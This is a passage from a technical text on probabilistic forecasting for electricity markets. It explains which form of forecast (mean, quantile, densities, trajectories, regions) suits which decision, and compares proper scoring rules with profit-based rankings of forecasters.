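Pinson derives the best offer for a wind producer who faces different prices for surplus and shortage. Suppose the producer sells *q* MWh a day ahead at a price of 50. If output *Y* turns out higher, the balancing market pays 46 for each surplus MWh. If output turns out lower, the producer must buy the missing energy at 66. Compared with selling exactly *Y* in advance, each surplus MWh therefore costs 4 and each missing MWh costs 16:

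revenue = 50*Y* − 4 max(*Y* − *q*, 0) − 16 max(*q* − *Y*, 0).

The producer can't influence the first term, assuming that the offer is too small to move the market price. Raising the offer slightly saves 4 per MWh if output exceeds the offer and costs 16 if it doesn't. If *F* is the forecast distribution of output, the best offer balances the two:

16*F*(*q*) = 4(1 − *F*(*q*)), so *F*(*q*) = 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2.

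The producer should offer the 20% quantile. This is the newsvendor problem with energy in place of stock, so in general the level of the quantile is the surplus cost divided by the sum of the surplus and shortage costs.

If forecast errors are normal with standard deviation *s*, an offer of *z* standard deviations above the mean has an expected cost of

*s*[20φ(*z*) + *z*(20Φ(*z*) − 4)],

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. The table gives the result for several offers.

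| Offer | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| 20% quantile | 5.60*s* |
| 20% quantile of a forecast with half the true spread | 6.15*s* |
| 20% quantile of a forecast with twice the true spread | 7.11*s* |
| Mean | 7.98*s* |
| 80% quantile | 15.70*s* |

Offering the 20% quantile instead of the mean reduces the cost by 30%. A producer who kept offering the mean would need a forecast with 30% less error to save as much. The quantile is still the better offer if the forecast understates the spread, or overstates it by a factor of less than about 2.3. These figures are only a guide because real wind-power forecasts are bounded and often skewed, but the rule for choosing the quantile holds for any continuous distribution.

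In this problem, greater forecast skill still has value when the producer uses the forecast sub-optimally. Reducing *s* by one unit saves 7.98 for a producer who offers the mean and 5.60 for one who offers the right quantile. The improvement is worth more to the producer who offers the mean because it also reduces the loss from not offering the right quantile.

The form of forecast the producer needs also depends on how the market settles imbalances. If surplus and shortage both settle at the same price β, revenue is (50 − β)*q* + β*Y*. The best offer is then the largest the rules allow if the expected value of β is below 50, and the smallest if it is above 50, so a forecast of output does not change the decision. Beykirch and colleagues find the equivalent result for a buyer with uncertain demand.

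### Marginal densities for costs that change

Balancing costs change from hour to hour, and the best quantile to offer changes with them. Suppose a forecaster supplies only the 20% quantile, and in some hours the costs reverse, to 16 for surplus and 4 for shortage. The best offer in those hours is the 80% quantile. A producer who still offers the 20% quantile pays 15.70*s*, almost twice the cost of offering the mean. With a marginal density for each hour, the producer can choose the best quantile for the current costs.

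Marginal densities are enough when each hour's decision affects only that hour's costs, because the expected cost of a day is the sum of the expected hourly costs, whether or not the hours are correlated. Beykirch and colleagues reach this result for a buyer with uncertain demand and a power plant that is cheap to start. This buyer needs a density of demand for every hour but only an expected price.

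Some decisions need a quantile of a quantity that nobody forecasts directly. Pinson's example is the reserve capacity a grid operator keeps to cover errors in demand and wind forecasts and breakdowns of power plants. The best reserve is a quantile of the combined shortfall, which doesn't correspond to any particular quantile of the wind forecast. If two independent, normally distributed errors have standard deviations of 3 and 4, their 95% quantiles add up to 11.5, but the 95% quantile of their sum is only 8.2, because the two errors are seldom large at the same time. The operator therefore has to combine the whole densities and know whether the errors are independent.

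The same problem can arise within a single hour. If a surplus costs the producer most when it is windy everywhere, the best offer depends on the joint distribution of output and balancing costs, and the formula that uses average costs no longer applies.

### The same hourly densities can require different storage

Suppose a wind farm has promised 10 MWh in each of two hours, and its output in each hour is equally likely to be 5 or 15 MWh. Output might be the same in both hours, either 15 or 5, or it might switch from 15 to 5 or from 5 to 15. Each hour's density and quantiles are the same in both cases.

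The farm can rent a battery that starts half full. If the deviations persist, the battery must absorb or supply 10 MWh over the two hours, which takes a capacity of 20 MWh. If they reverse, it absorbs or supplies at most 5 MWh before the flow changes direction, so a capacity of 10 MWh is enough.

Suppose each MWh of capacity costs 3 to rent and each MWh of uncovered deviation costs 10, ignoring energy losses and the value of any leftover charge. If the deviations persist, a 20 MWh battery costs 60, while a 10 MWh battery costs 30 and leaves 5 MWh uncovered, for a total of 80. If the deviations reverse, the 10 MWh battery covers everything for 30.

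An operator who receives only the hourly densities has to guess how the hours are related. If the operator assumes that they are independent, he or she expects the deviations to persist half the time. Increasing the capacity from 10 to 20 would then save an average of 25 for an extra rent of 30, so the operator rents 10. If the deviations in fact always persist, renting 10 costs 80, while renting 20 would have cost 60. The hourly densities are already correct, so improving them can't prevent this mistake.

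No single assumption about dependence is cautious for every purpose. If a backup plant covers the deviations instead of a battery, persistent deviations are easy to handle because the plant can keep its output steady. If the deviations reverse, the plant has to change its output by 10 MWh from one hour to the next, which may exceed its ramping limit. Dependence between locations matters for networks too, because the separate output densities of two wind farms don't show how often both will produce at full power and overload a cable they share.

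Joint distributions for pairs of hours fall between forecasts for separate hours and complete trajectories. Beykirch and colleagues conclude that a plant with start-up costs needs joint distributions only for adjacent hours, because whether it has to start depends on whether it was running in the hour before. This works if demand or price in an hour alone determines whether the plant runs in that hour. But an operator may keep a plant running through a lull to avoid restarting it. That choice depends on how long the lull will last, which distributions for pairs of hours don't show.

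Correlation between forecast errors can also matter to a risk-averse user when the mean would otherwise be enough. Suppose the battery operator expects a gap of 15 between the buying price and the selling price, and each price has a normal error with a standard deviation of 10. The probability that the trade loses money is 0.9% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8, and 14% if they are independent. The expected profit is the same, so an operator who cares only about the average would trade in both cases, but one with a strict limit on losses might not. For a producer who sells in both hours, positive correlation instead makes the total more uncertain.

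Weron and Maciejowska (2026), in *From electricity prices to profits*, forecast the distribution of a battery's daily profit by calculating the profit for each of a set of trajectories of 24 hourly prices. This required no further assumptions. One of the competing methods produced only hourly quantiles, so for that method they had to assume that the hours were independent. On German and Spanish prices, a version of their own method gave higher profits and lower downside risk. The methods also differed in their hourly forecasts, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of modelling dependence between hours.

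### Prediction regions for robust decisions

Some users choose the action that does best in the worst case within a set of plausible outcomes, an approach called robust optimisation. They need only the set, because probabilities within it don't affect their choice. Pinson (2021), in *Probabilistic forecasting*, suggested issuing forecasts as ellipsoids or polyhedra for this purpose, and for chance-constrained problems, in which a limit must hold with a stated probability. A polyhedron is a region with flat sides, such as one defined by limits on the output in each hour and on the total.

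A set of hourly intervals is a poor substitute for a joint region. If the errors in 24 hours were independent, all 24 outcomes would fall inside their 90% intervals on only 8% of days. The intervals can also include combinations that never occur. In the storage example where deviations reverse, the hourly ranges of 5 to 15 allow an output of 15 in both hours. A robust operator relying on these ranges would rent a battery of 20 when 10 is enough. A region that also limited the total to 20 MWh would lead to the right choice.

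### Scores for trajectories

The usual score for trajectories is the energy score, which extends the CRPS to several quantities at once. Lettner et al. (2026), in *Assessing the Performance-Efficiency Trade-off of Foundation Models in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting*, give the definition, which in its most common form is

ES(*F*, *y*) = E‖*Y* − *y*‖ − ½E‖*Y* − *Y*′‖.

Here *Y* and *Y*′ are independent draws from the forecast, *y* is the observed path and ‖·‖ is the Euclidean distance. For a finite set of trajectories, the score is their average distance from the observed path minus half their average distance from each other.

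The variogram score concentrates on dependence. It compares the observed differences between hours with the differences that the forecast implied:

VS(*F*, *y*) = Σ *w*ᵢⱼ (|*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ|ᵖ − E|*Y*ᵢ − *Y*ⱼ|ᵖ)²,

where the sum runs over all pairs of hours and the weights *w*ᵢⱼ are not negative. The order *p* is often 0.5, which, according to *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021), makes the score most responsive to small differences between hours.

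The storage example shows how these scores behave. Suppose the deviations actually persist and four forecasters describe them differently. The variogram score uses an order of 0.5 and a weight of 1.

| Forecast | Average hourly CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score | CRPS of the two-hour total | Battery rented | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviations persist | 2.5 | 3.54 | 0 | 5 | 20 | 60 |
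| Hours are independent | 2.5 | 4.27 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 10 | 80 |
| Deviations reverse | 2.5 | 6.46 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| No deviation in either hour | 5 | 7.07 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 100 |

The hourly CRPS is the same for the first three forecasts, although the first saves the user 20. The variogram score separates them clearly, but because it depends only on differences between hours, it also gives a perfect score to the forecast of no deviation, which leads to the most expensive decision. As *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) explains, the energy score is strictly proper, while the variogram score is only proper. The variogram score should therefore be used with a score that evaluates the hourly densities.

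The energy score is often much less sensitive to dependence than this extreme example suggests. For example, a forecast of two normal variables with a correlation of 0.8 might give the correct density for each but treat them as independent. Its expected energy score would be only about 3% worse than the correct forecast's, but its expected variogram score of order 0.5 would be more than twice as high. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) also found the energy score less sensitive than the variogram score in simulations with wrong correlations, where the variogram score changed by about 25% in one setting. A bigger percentage change isn't always easier to detect, because the score's daily values may also vary more.

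One can also apply an ordinary score to the quantity that matters for the decision. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) describes the variogram score as a squared error applied to transformed pairs, and recommends building other interpretable scores in the same way. For the battery, a natural choice is the CRPS of the two-hour total, which ranks the forecast of persistence first and does not reward the forecast of no deviation. But it would miss errors that cancel within the total, which matter for ramping.

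Long trajectories are hard to score reliably. Pinson warns that when trajectories cover many hours and places but there are few days of data, the average of even a proper score may not reflect the forecasts' true quality. No general score is certain to match the user's results. *On the Value of Probabilistic Forecasts for the Stochastic Optimization* (Beykirch, 2025) tested several scores on two artificial energy problems. The CRPS was often the best at identifying useful forecasts, but its performance depended heavily on the problem and its parameters.

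### How much a richer form adds

A decision that in theory requires a joint distribution may gain very little from it in practice. Beykirch and colleagues simulated a plant that submits price-dependent offers for each of two hours, with normally distributed prices. Without start-up costs, the plant did no better using marginal densities or the joint distribution than using expected prices. The benefit of a distribution increased gradually as start-up costs made up a larger share of total costs, but the joint distribution was significantly better than the marginal densities only when the prices were very strongly correlated.

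Tests on real systems also showed limits to the benefit. Beykirch found that probabilistic demand forecasts significantly improved the schedules for a university campus, while expected values were enough for prices, as the theory predicts. Joint forecasts of demand across several hours did no better than separate hourly ones. *Quantifying the value of probabilistic forecasts when trading renewable hybrid power parks* (2024), a Nordic study of sites that combine wind, solar and batteries, found that a more advanced probabilistic model brought no significant gain over a simple one.

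Richer forms also require more computation. Beykirch and colleagues point out that an optimiser needs many more samples to represent a distribution over many hours, so a simpler forecast can give better results if it contains everything the decision needs. Some trajectories are easy to produce, though. In one method that Weron and Maciejowska tested, the forecaster takes the 24 hourly errors from each of the past 182 days and adds each day's set to tomorrow's point forecast. This gives 182 trajectories that keep the usual relation between the hours. Chen, Lerch and colleagues (2025) used a more complex method in *Probabilistic intraday electricity price forecasting using generative machine learning*. They trained a neural network on the energy score to generate price paths for the last hours of trading, and its paths led to higher profits than those of two statistical methods.

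The user's ability to handle the forecast may matter more than the cost of producing it. Pinson suggested in 2021 that the biggest challenge might still be getting users to adopt probabilistic forecasts. A density also allows mistakes that a single number doesn't. Suppose a wind producer usually picks the right quantile but sometimes confuses surplus with shortage and offers the 80% quantile instead of the 20% one. On average, the density is better than the mean only if this happens in fewer than about 24% of hours.

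In many cases the forecaster can do the difficult calculation and send the user something simpler. Some grid operators in the United States and Australia have trouble with rapid rises and falls in wind power, and Pinson describes forecasts of these "ramp events" that use the operator's own definition of an event. The forecaster needs trajectories to calculate the probability of a ramp, but the operator receives only that one number. A producer with stable balancing costs could receive only the quantile it needs. This works only while the forecaster knows the user's current costs and limits. If these change often, or if many different users rely on the same forecast, the forecaster should supply the density or the trajectories as well.

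The table matches common decisions with the simplest sufficient form, assuming a user who minimises average cost unless the entry states otherwise.

| Decision | Sufficient form | Matching score | Typical misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trading schedule with uncertain prices | Mean | The loss from the schedule chosen, or squared error as an approximation | Using the median or the most likely price as if it were the mean |
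| Protect or do nothing | Event probability | Excess expense at the user's cost-loss ratio | Acting at the wrong trigger |
| One order or offer with known shortage and surplus costs | Quantile | Quantile score at the required level | Ordering or offering the mean |
| Separate hourly decisions with changing costs | Marginal densities | CRPS, or quantile scores at the levels in use | Keeping the same quantile when costs change |
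| Price-dependent offers from a plant with start-up costs | Joint distributions for adjacent hours | Energy and variogram scores for pairs of hours | Treating the hours as independent |
| Storage, ramping, shared networks, or aversion to risk in a total | Trajectories | Energy score with a variogram score, or the CRPS of the relevant total or change | Adding up hourly quantiles |
| Protection against the worst case in a plausible set | Prediction region | How often the region contains the outcome, together with its size | Combining hourly intervals into a box |

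## Ranking forecasters by the results of decisions

If no general score is certain to match a user's results, one could instead rank forecasters by the money their forecasts make. *Probabilistic forecasting with a hybrid Factor-QRA approach* (2023) gives two reasons for doing this with electricity price forecasts. Profit can be used to compare forecasters who aim to minimise different penalties for error, and it shows how useful a forecast is in practice. The usual test simulates using a battery to buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. The ranking then depends on the trading strategy as well as the forecasts.

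### A trading rule that rewards exaggerated spread

Hirsch and Ziel (2026), in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies*, examined a rule that many studies have used to rank probabilistic price forecasts. It has three steps:

1. The trader finds the hours of the next day with the lowest and highest median forecasts, and plans to buy in the first and sell in the second.
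2. The trader chooses a level α below one half, then offers to buy at any price up to the 1 − α quantile for the cheap hour and to sell at any price down to the α quantile for the expensive hour.
3. The exchange sets the prices, and the trade goes through only if both prices are within the trader's limits.

The third step simplifies the original version, which Serafin and Uniejewski (2024) describe in *Ranking probabilistic forecasting models with different loss functions*. In that version, the exchange can accept one order without the other. A battery that started the day half full may then end it full or empty, and the trader has to place an extra order at the market price the next day. Hirsch and Ziel linked the two orders because these extra orders make the distribution of profits intractable.

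Suppose a battery holds 1 MWh and loses no energy. The two prices are independent and normally distributed, with means of 50 and 100 and a standard deviation of 10. If α is 0.25 and the forecast is correct, the trader pays at most 57 and accepts at least 93. Each order has a 75% chance of success, so both succeed and the trade goes through on 56% of days. If the forecaster doubles the standard deviation, the limits become 63 and 87, and the trade goes through on 83% of days. The table also shows a second case, with means of 90 and 100 and a standard deviation of 20.

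| Forecast spread | Days with a trade | Profit per trade, wide gap | Profit per day, wide gap | Profit per trade, narrow gap | Profit per day, narrow gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the true spread | 40% | 61.9 | 24.7 | 33.9 | 13.5 |
| True spread | 56% | 58.5 | 32.9 | 26.9 | 15.2 |
| Twice the true spread | 83% | 53.5 | 44.5 | 17.0 | 14.2 |

When the gap is wide, the exaggerated forecast earns 35% more than the true one. The true forecast does badly because the quantile rule sets the trader's limits too strictly. A trader who can sell for about 100 has no reason to refuse to buy at 60. The best buying limit is the average price at which the trader will then sell, and the best selling limit is the average price the trader will have paid. The rule uses neither average, so exaggerating the spread partly corrects the limits. Trading every day without limits would earn 50.

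Hirsch and Ziel prove the general point by writing the expected profit as the probability that the trade goes through times the average profit if it does. A wider forecast raises the probability but lowers the average profit, and either effect can be larger. The rule therefore induces an improper score, as does any rule under which another forecast would have led the user to a better action.

Their first simulation multiplied the true spread by different factors while varying α, the price gap and the volatility. Exaggerating the spread raised profits with the wide gap and low volatility of the first case above. With narrower gaps and more volatile prices, it lowered profits when α was small, because the rule began to accept trades that lost money. In the narrow-gap example with α at 0.10, doubling the spread would reduce the daily profit from 14.4 to 10.5.

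The second simulation used the narrow gap and introduced correlations of 0.4 and 0.8 between the two prices. As the correlation rose, fewer trades went through, and profits fell at higher values of α. Correlated prices tend to be low on the same days, when the order to buy often succeeds but the order to sell fails. In the example with α at 0.25, a correlation of 0.8 reduces the share of days with a trade from 56% to about 50%. Positive correlation also makes the difference between the two prices more predictable, which should help a cautious trader, but a trader following the rule can't benefit because the rule sets each limit separately.

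On actual German prices, Hirsch and Ziel's most skilful models still earned the highest total profit under the rule, despite these faults. By profit per MWh, simpler regression models ranked ahead when α was high and the more skilful models ranked ahead when it was low. Forecasts drawn at random from past prices also earned more in total once the trader's limits were wide enough, but partly because the trader accepted more loss-making trades.

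### Many wrong forecasts lead to the same trades

A better decision rule would remove the reward for exaggeration. If the trader always picks the trades with the highest expected profit according to the forecast, the profit is a proper score with its sign reversed. The score isn't strictly proper, because very different forecasts can lead to the same trades.

Suppose a day has only six hours and a battery of 1 MWh again loses no energy.

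| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual price | 20 | 30 | 60 | 70 | 90 | 100 |
| Wrong forecast | 20 | 80 | 70 | 30 | 40 | 100 |

If the battery can charge or discharge fully in an hour, its owner should buy in hour 1 and sell in hour 6. The wrong forecast leads to the same trades, so the owner earns 80, as much as with perfect foresight, and a test on this battery would give the forecast a perfect score. If the battery needs two hours to charge and two to discharge, its owner should buy half a MWh in each of hours 1 and 2 and sell in hours 5 and 6, for a profit of 70. With the wrong forecast, the owner buys in hours 1 and 4, sells in hours 2 and 6, and earns only 20.

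Hirsch and Ziel construct similar examples for batteries that take one, two and four hours to charge. They conclude that trading results have low discriminatory power, meaning that the results often don't distinguish good forecasts from bad ones. Errors that don't show up in the results for one battery can show up when the battery is changed.

Errors can also cancel in forecasts of risk. Suppose two prices have standard deviations of 10 and a correlation of 0.5, so the difference between them also has a standard deviation of 10. A forecast that doubles both standard deviations and puts the correlation at 0.875 gives the same distribution for the difference. Even a risk-averse trader would act the same way on both forecasts, although the wrong forecast would be dangerous for someone who only buys.

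Scoring only the hours that matter to the battery is difficult because, as Hirsch and Ziel point out, those hours depend on the forecast as well as on the prices, and existing methods for weighting scores don't allow for that.

### Higher profits from misjudged risk

For their main test, Hirsch and Ziel fitted seven forecasting models to German electricity prices from 2015 to 2018 and tested them on prices from 2019 to 2023. They used each model's forecasts to simulate trading with a 10 MWh battery. Each run aimed to maximise either expected profit or the average profit in the worst 50%, 25% or 10% of cases, a criterion called conditional value at risk.

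When the battery was operated to maximise expected profit, the forecasts with the best CRPS, 10.8, were also the most profitable. They came from a distributional model, which predicts the whole distribution of each hour's price. Under the two more cautious criteria, the most profitable forecasts came from a regression model with a CRPS of 13.5, which predicts the mean price and adds errors sampled from the past.

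The regression model's estimates of the risk of its trades were also very inaccurate. Each forecast implies a profit level that the battery should fall below on only 10% of days. The table shows how often actual profit fell below this level for a one-hour battery with one cycle a day, traded to maximise average profit in the worst 10% of cases.

| Forecast | CRPS | Energy score | Days below the 10% limit |
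|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of past days | 56.3 | 291.1 | 7% |
| Last week's prices plus past errors | 29.2 | 160.6 | 43% |
| Regression model with past errors | 13.5 | 79.2 | 32% |
| Distributional model, independent hours | 10.8 | 65.0 | 24% |
| Distributional model, correlated hours | 10.8 | 62.7 | 19% |

A forecast that understates risk can raise average profit by making a cautious trader less cautious. Suppose a trade earns 20 with probability 0.8 and loses 30 with probability 0.2. It earns 10 on average, but a trader who cares only about the worst 10% of cases would refuse it. If a forecaster wrongly promises that the trade can't lose, the trader accepts and earns more on average, but takes a risk they wanted to avoid. Total profit is the wrong measure of value for this trader, because their utility depends on the bad outcomes.

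Adjusting profit for its variability can also be misleading. The Sharpe ratio divides the average profit by its standard deviation. The random sample of past days had by far the worst CRPS, but it achieved surprisingly high Sharpe ratios under the cautious criteria. The battery traded so conservatively with this forecast that profits were low but steady.

The models' predictions of risk for their own trades are difficult to compare because each model recommends different trades, and the profit from safe trades is easier to predict. Hirsch and Ziel therefore cross-score the decisions. They take the trades that one model recommends, use every model to forecast the profit from those trades, and score the forecasts against the actual profit. If another model predicts the profit significantly better than the one that recommended the trades, the trader has reason to distrust the recommendation.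 They use the quantile score for the profit limit, and a second score that assesses the limit together with the average profit below it, because no proper score exists for that average alone.

The distributional models had the best scores on the trades that every model recommended. The random sample of past days did surprisingly well on the regression models' trades, especially under strong risk aversion. Cross-scoring thus revealed a weakness that was not visible in total profit. However, it tests forecasts only for the hours of the recommended trades, so missing a good opportunity at another time, or correctly recommending no trade, has little effect on a model's score.

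The number of trades allowed in the battery simulation also affected the comparison. Many studies allow one purchase and one sale a day. This limit makes no difference to a one-hour battery that maximises expected profit, but a cautious trader may want to spread the risk over several hours. When Hirsch and Ziel allowed up to 24 orders a day, profits under the cautious criteria rose, most of all for the random sample of past days and the distributional model with independent hours. The tighter limit had therefore exaggerated the benefit of modelling correlations.

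### Accuracy, price shape and battery profits

Point forecasts can be equally accurate but differ greatly in value. *Statistical and economic evaluation of forecasts in electricity markets* (Maciejowska, Lipiecki and Uniejewski, 2025) gives an example of two price forecasts, each with a root mean squared error (RMSE) of 10 and a mean absolute error (MAE) of 9. A battery owner earned €24.68 using one and €0.16 using the other. The errors of the more profitable forecast all had the same sign, so it followed the shape of the day's prices even though it missed their level. A battery owner needs only the shape to choose when to buy and sell.

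To test this more widely, they produced 192 forecasts of German prices for 2020 to 2024, using three types of model with different settings. They then simulated trading on these forecasts with two 3 MWh batteries, one that charged in a single hour and one that charged in three consecutive hours. The table shows the absolute value of the rank correlation between profit and each measure of forecast quality.

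| Measure of quality | One-hour battery | Three-hour battery |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| MAE | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Correlation between forecast and actual prices within the day | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Error in the hours of the lowest and highest prices | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Price difference caused by choosing the wrong hours | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The strongest result in the table is for the last measure, which compares actual prices in the hours the forecast picked with the day's actual highest and lowest prices. This is not very surprising, because for a one-hour battery that comparison is almost the same as calculating the lost profit. The correlation between forecast and actual prices is more informative because it doesn't refer to the battery's trades, but it also became less reliable. Its link with the one-hour battery's profit fell to 0.26 by the end of the period.

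The measure based on hours failed for a clearer reason. As solar power expanded, German electricity prices began to have two daily lows, one at night and one at midday. A forecaster who picks the wrong low may be wrong by twelve hours but cost the battery's operator almost nothing.

The weak correlations for RMSE and MAE also depend on which forecasts are compared. Maciejowska and colleagues compared many variants of three reasonable models, and differences in accuracy among similar forecasts may predict profit poorly. Hirsch and Ziel included some very crude forecasts, with an almost fivefold range in MAE, and found that the most accurate model also had the highest expected profit.

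Other comparisons of good models have produced mixed results. Serafin and Nitka (2025), in *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting*, found that the method with the lowest RMSE in nearly all years and markets didn't earn the most. On one European exchange, improvements in accuracy were not correlated with improvements in profit per trade. The link was clearer in the Spanish and New England markets, though only the most accurate methods beat the benchmark economically. *Forecasting Electricity Prices* adds that a trader who correctly predicts which of two markets will pay more in a larger share of hours may not earn more, because being right in many hours with tiny price differences may be worth less than being right in a few hours with large ones.

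For a similar reason, total profit can reflect one unusual period. In the study by Maciejowska and colleagues, the one-hour battery would have earned an average of €6 per MWh a day with perfect foresight in 2020 and €143 in 2022. A ranking by total profit over the five years would give 2022 more than twenty times the weight of 2020. The choice of forecast still mattered in most years. In 2024 the battery earned about €103 with the best of the 192 forecasts and €83 with the worst, compared with €109 with perfect foresight.

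### Scores built from a stated decision

One can build a proper score from a stated decision by assuming that the decision-maker uses the forecast optimally, instead of simulating a rule that traders use. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (Gerding, Reich and colleagues, 2023) does this for an official who must divide a fixed stock of medical supplies between regions and wants to minimise unmet need.

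The official does best by giving every region the same probability of having enough. If the probabilities differed, moving a unit to the region with the greater risk of shortage would reduce the expected unmet need. Each region therefore receives the same quantile of its own forecast, set at the level that uses up the stock. The allocation score is the resulting unmet need minus the part that nobody could have avoided with that stock.

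Suppose there are 10 units for two regions, and the optimal allocation under the forecast is 2 and 8. If the regions turn out to need 1 and 10, the second is short by 2. Total need was 11, so even perfect foresight would have left a shortage of 1. The allocation score is the difference, 1. In Gerding and colleagues' example, which uses exponential distributions, doubling the expected need in both regions changes neither the allocation nor the score. The allocation score rewards knowing where the need will be greatest, but not how great it will be, which an official deciding how much to buy would need to know.

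Gerding and colleagues applied the allocation score to forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States during the Omicron wave, assuming a stock of 15,000 units. They compared it with the weighted interval score, a standard measure that approximates the CRPS. For 3 January 2022, near the peak, the JHUAPL-Bucky model had the second-best interval score of ten models but the third-worst allocation score. Its forecasts were close to the actual admissions in many states, but the allocation based on them gave too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. The CU-select model tended to predict too few admissions everywhere and came fourth on the interval score, but it had the best allocation score because its forecasts reflected the states' relative needs more accurately.

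The rankings were more alike when averaged over 13 weeks. The same four models took the first four places on both scores, although the leader on the interval score came fourth on the allocation score. More surprisingly, a simple benchmark that divided the supplies in proportion to population did better on the allocation score than every individual model, and only one combination of several models' forecasts beat it. The interval score can't be used to evaluate this benchmark, because it applies only to forecasts.

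The allocation score distinguishes between forecasts mainly when supply is close to need. In early December and late February, when 15,000 units were more than enough, the average avoidable shortage was below 100. Gerding and colleagues also average the score over different stock sizes for cases where the stock is uncertain. The application was hypothetical, and the forecasters had submitted 23 quantiles without knowing how an analyst would turn them into allocations. The score is no longer guaranteed to be proper when an analyst fills in the rest of the distribution afterwards. Forecasters could avoid this problem by submitting their allocations directly.

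Laugesen, Thyer and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible forecast value metric suitable for a wide range of decisions*, extended relative value to decisions with more than two actions and to risk-averse users. Their relative utility value is

(*U*forecast − *U*reference) / (*U*perfect − *U*reference),

where each *U* is the average utility of the outcomes after the user has chosen the best amount to spend given the information available. In their model, every unit of spending prevents up to 1/θ units of damage. A user with a ratio θ of 0.2 who spends 10 can prevent damage of up to 50, and any protection beyond the actual damage is wasted. With a yes-or-no event, a risk-neutral user and a few other assumptions, the measure reduces to ordinary relative value.

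One study compared streamflow forecasts for the Murray River in Australia with the river's long-run record. For users with cost-loss ratios above 0.6, the long-run record was more useful in the second week if the decision depended only on whether the flow would be among the highest 10%. The forecast was more useful if the user could adjust spending to five classes of flow, or to the exact flow. An analyst who simplified either of these decisions to a yes-or-no choice would have told such users to ignore a useful forecast. The study compared one forecasting system with a reference, so it doesn't show whether the ranking of two rival forecasters would also change with the type of decision.

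Risk aversion made little difference to the value of forecasts for moderately high flows. For roughly the highest 2% of flows, where damage was greatest, risk-averse users gained more from the forecast than risk-neutral ones.

These values assume optimal use, which may not describe the actual users. Laugesen and colleagues learned from the Murray–Darling Basin Authority that operators act at fixed probability thresholds. In their results for the first week, a user with a ratio of 0.8 gained about 60% of the value of perfect information by acting at a threshold of 0.9. At a threshold of 0.1, the same user did worse than with the long-run record. A high relative utility value measures what the operators could gain from the forecast if they chose their actions optimally, rather than what they gain now.

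### One application or many

Ranking forecasters by results is most justified when the decision is stable. The owner of a one-hour battery does not benefit from better forecasts of hours in which the battery never trades. Hirsch and Ziel acknowledge that, on this view, statistical rankings are arguably obsolete, and that one could even train the forecasting model directly on the results of the decision.

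The argument against ranking forecasters by the results of decisions is that decisions change and many people share the same forecast. For example, the owner of a one-hour battery may later buy a slower one. Maciejowska and colleagues note that many firms buy forecasts from outside suppliers and use them in generation, trading and risk management, which have different costs. Gerding and colleagues note that some uses, such as keeping the public informed about an epidemic, may be impossible to express as a loss.

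Hirsch and Ziel see a strong case that forecasts with good strictly proper scores will also do well across a range of decisions. That is a reasonable expectation, but a better average score doesn't guarantee better results for every user, even if they all act optimally.

A single user who is choosing between forecasts and won't change their decision rule should compare the forecasts' results under that rule, measured by what they care about. For the trader with α at 0.25 and a wide price gap, the exaggerated forecast is the better purchase. But this ranking depends on the rule as well as the forecasts. If the trader dropped the price limits, both forecasts would lead to the same trades and earn 50 a day, more than either earns with the limits.

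The same comparison is a bad basis for paying forecasters because it would reward them for exaggerating. If the payment is meant to reflect one known decision, a score that assumes optimal use is safer because it is proper. Organisers of a forecasting competition for hospital supplies could pay forecasters by the allocation score if they announced it in advance.

A strictly proper score should come first when developing a general forecast or publishing one for users with different needs, because any error in the forecast distribution worsens the expected score. Results from specific decisions can then show whether the remaining errors matter to particular users. Hirsch and Ziel recommend reporting proper scores, tests of decision quality and economic results together, and investigating any disagreement between them.

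## Designing a simulation of forecast quality and value

When a forecast's score doesn't match its economic results, analysts often can't tell why from a historical record. Real forecasts tend to have several faults at once, the record may contain only a few costly days, and nobody knows the true probabilities. In a simulation, the analyst sets the true probabilities, gives each forecast known faults, and tests it on users with known decision rules.

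### The steps in order

1. Define the process that produces the outcomes, and what a forecaster could know about it. A formula supplies unlimited data and known probabilities. A historical record keeps features that a formula may miss, such as long droughts.
2. Generate forecasts of controlled quality, varying each fault separately and in combination. At least one setting should resemble real forecasts. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026), for example, scales the forecast errors by 0.1, 1, 3, 6 and 10, where 1 roughly matches real day-ahead price forecasts.
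3. Fix the decision problems, including their costs, their constraints and the measure of success.
4. Fix several decision rules. These should include the optimal action for a forecast taken at face value, a rule that also corrects for the forecast's track record, the best fixed action without a forecast, and the mistakes that real users make.
5. Run every combination of forecast, problem and rule on the same outcomes.
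6. Compare value with skill separately for each rule and each set of costs.

The analyst should choose the measure of success before seeing the results. In *When better traffic forecasts fail to improve signal control*, exact knowledge of future traffic lengthened queues by 3.4% but reduced the time that roads spent nearly full by 3.8%. Neither change was clearly different from zero, but an analyst who chose the measure afterwards could have reported either success or failure.

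### Separating the faults of a forecast

Suppose a wind farm's output in a certain hour varies from day to day, following a normal distribution with a mean of 100 MWh and a standard deviation of 20 MWh. The analyst can control what a forecaster knows by building the output as 100 plus five independent random components with variances of 144, 112, 80, 48 and 16, which add up to 400, the square of 20. A forecaster who sees none of the components can give only the long-run distribution. If the forecaster sees the first two, the other three leave a variance of 144, or a standard deviation of 12 MWh.

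If the forecaster states the remaining uncertainty correctly, the forecast is calibrated, and seeing another component can never harm a user who acts optimally. The analyst can then make the forecast worse in four ways:

- To remove information, hide a component and widen the forecast to match.
- To add bias, shift the whole forecast up or down by a fixed amount.
- To make the spread wrong, multiply the stated standard deviation and leave the centre alone.
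- To make the dependence wrong, keep the distribution for each hour but change how the hours vary together.

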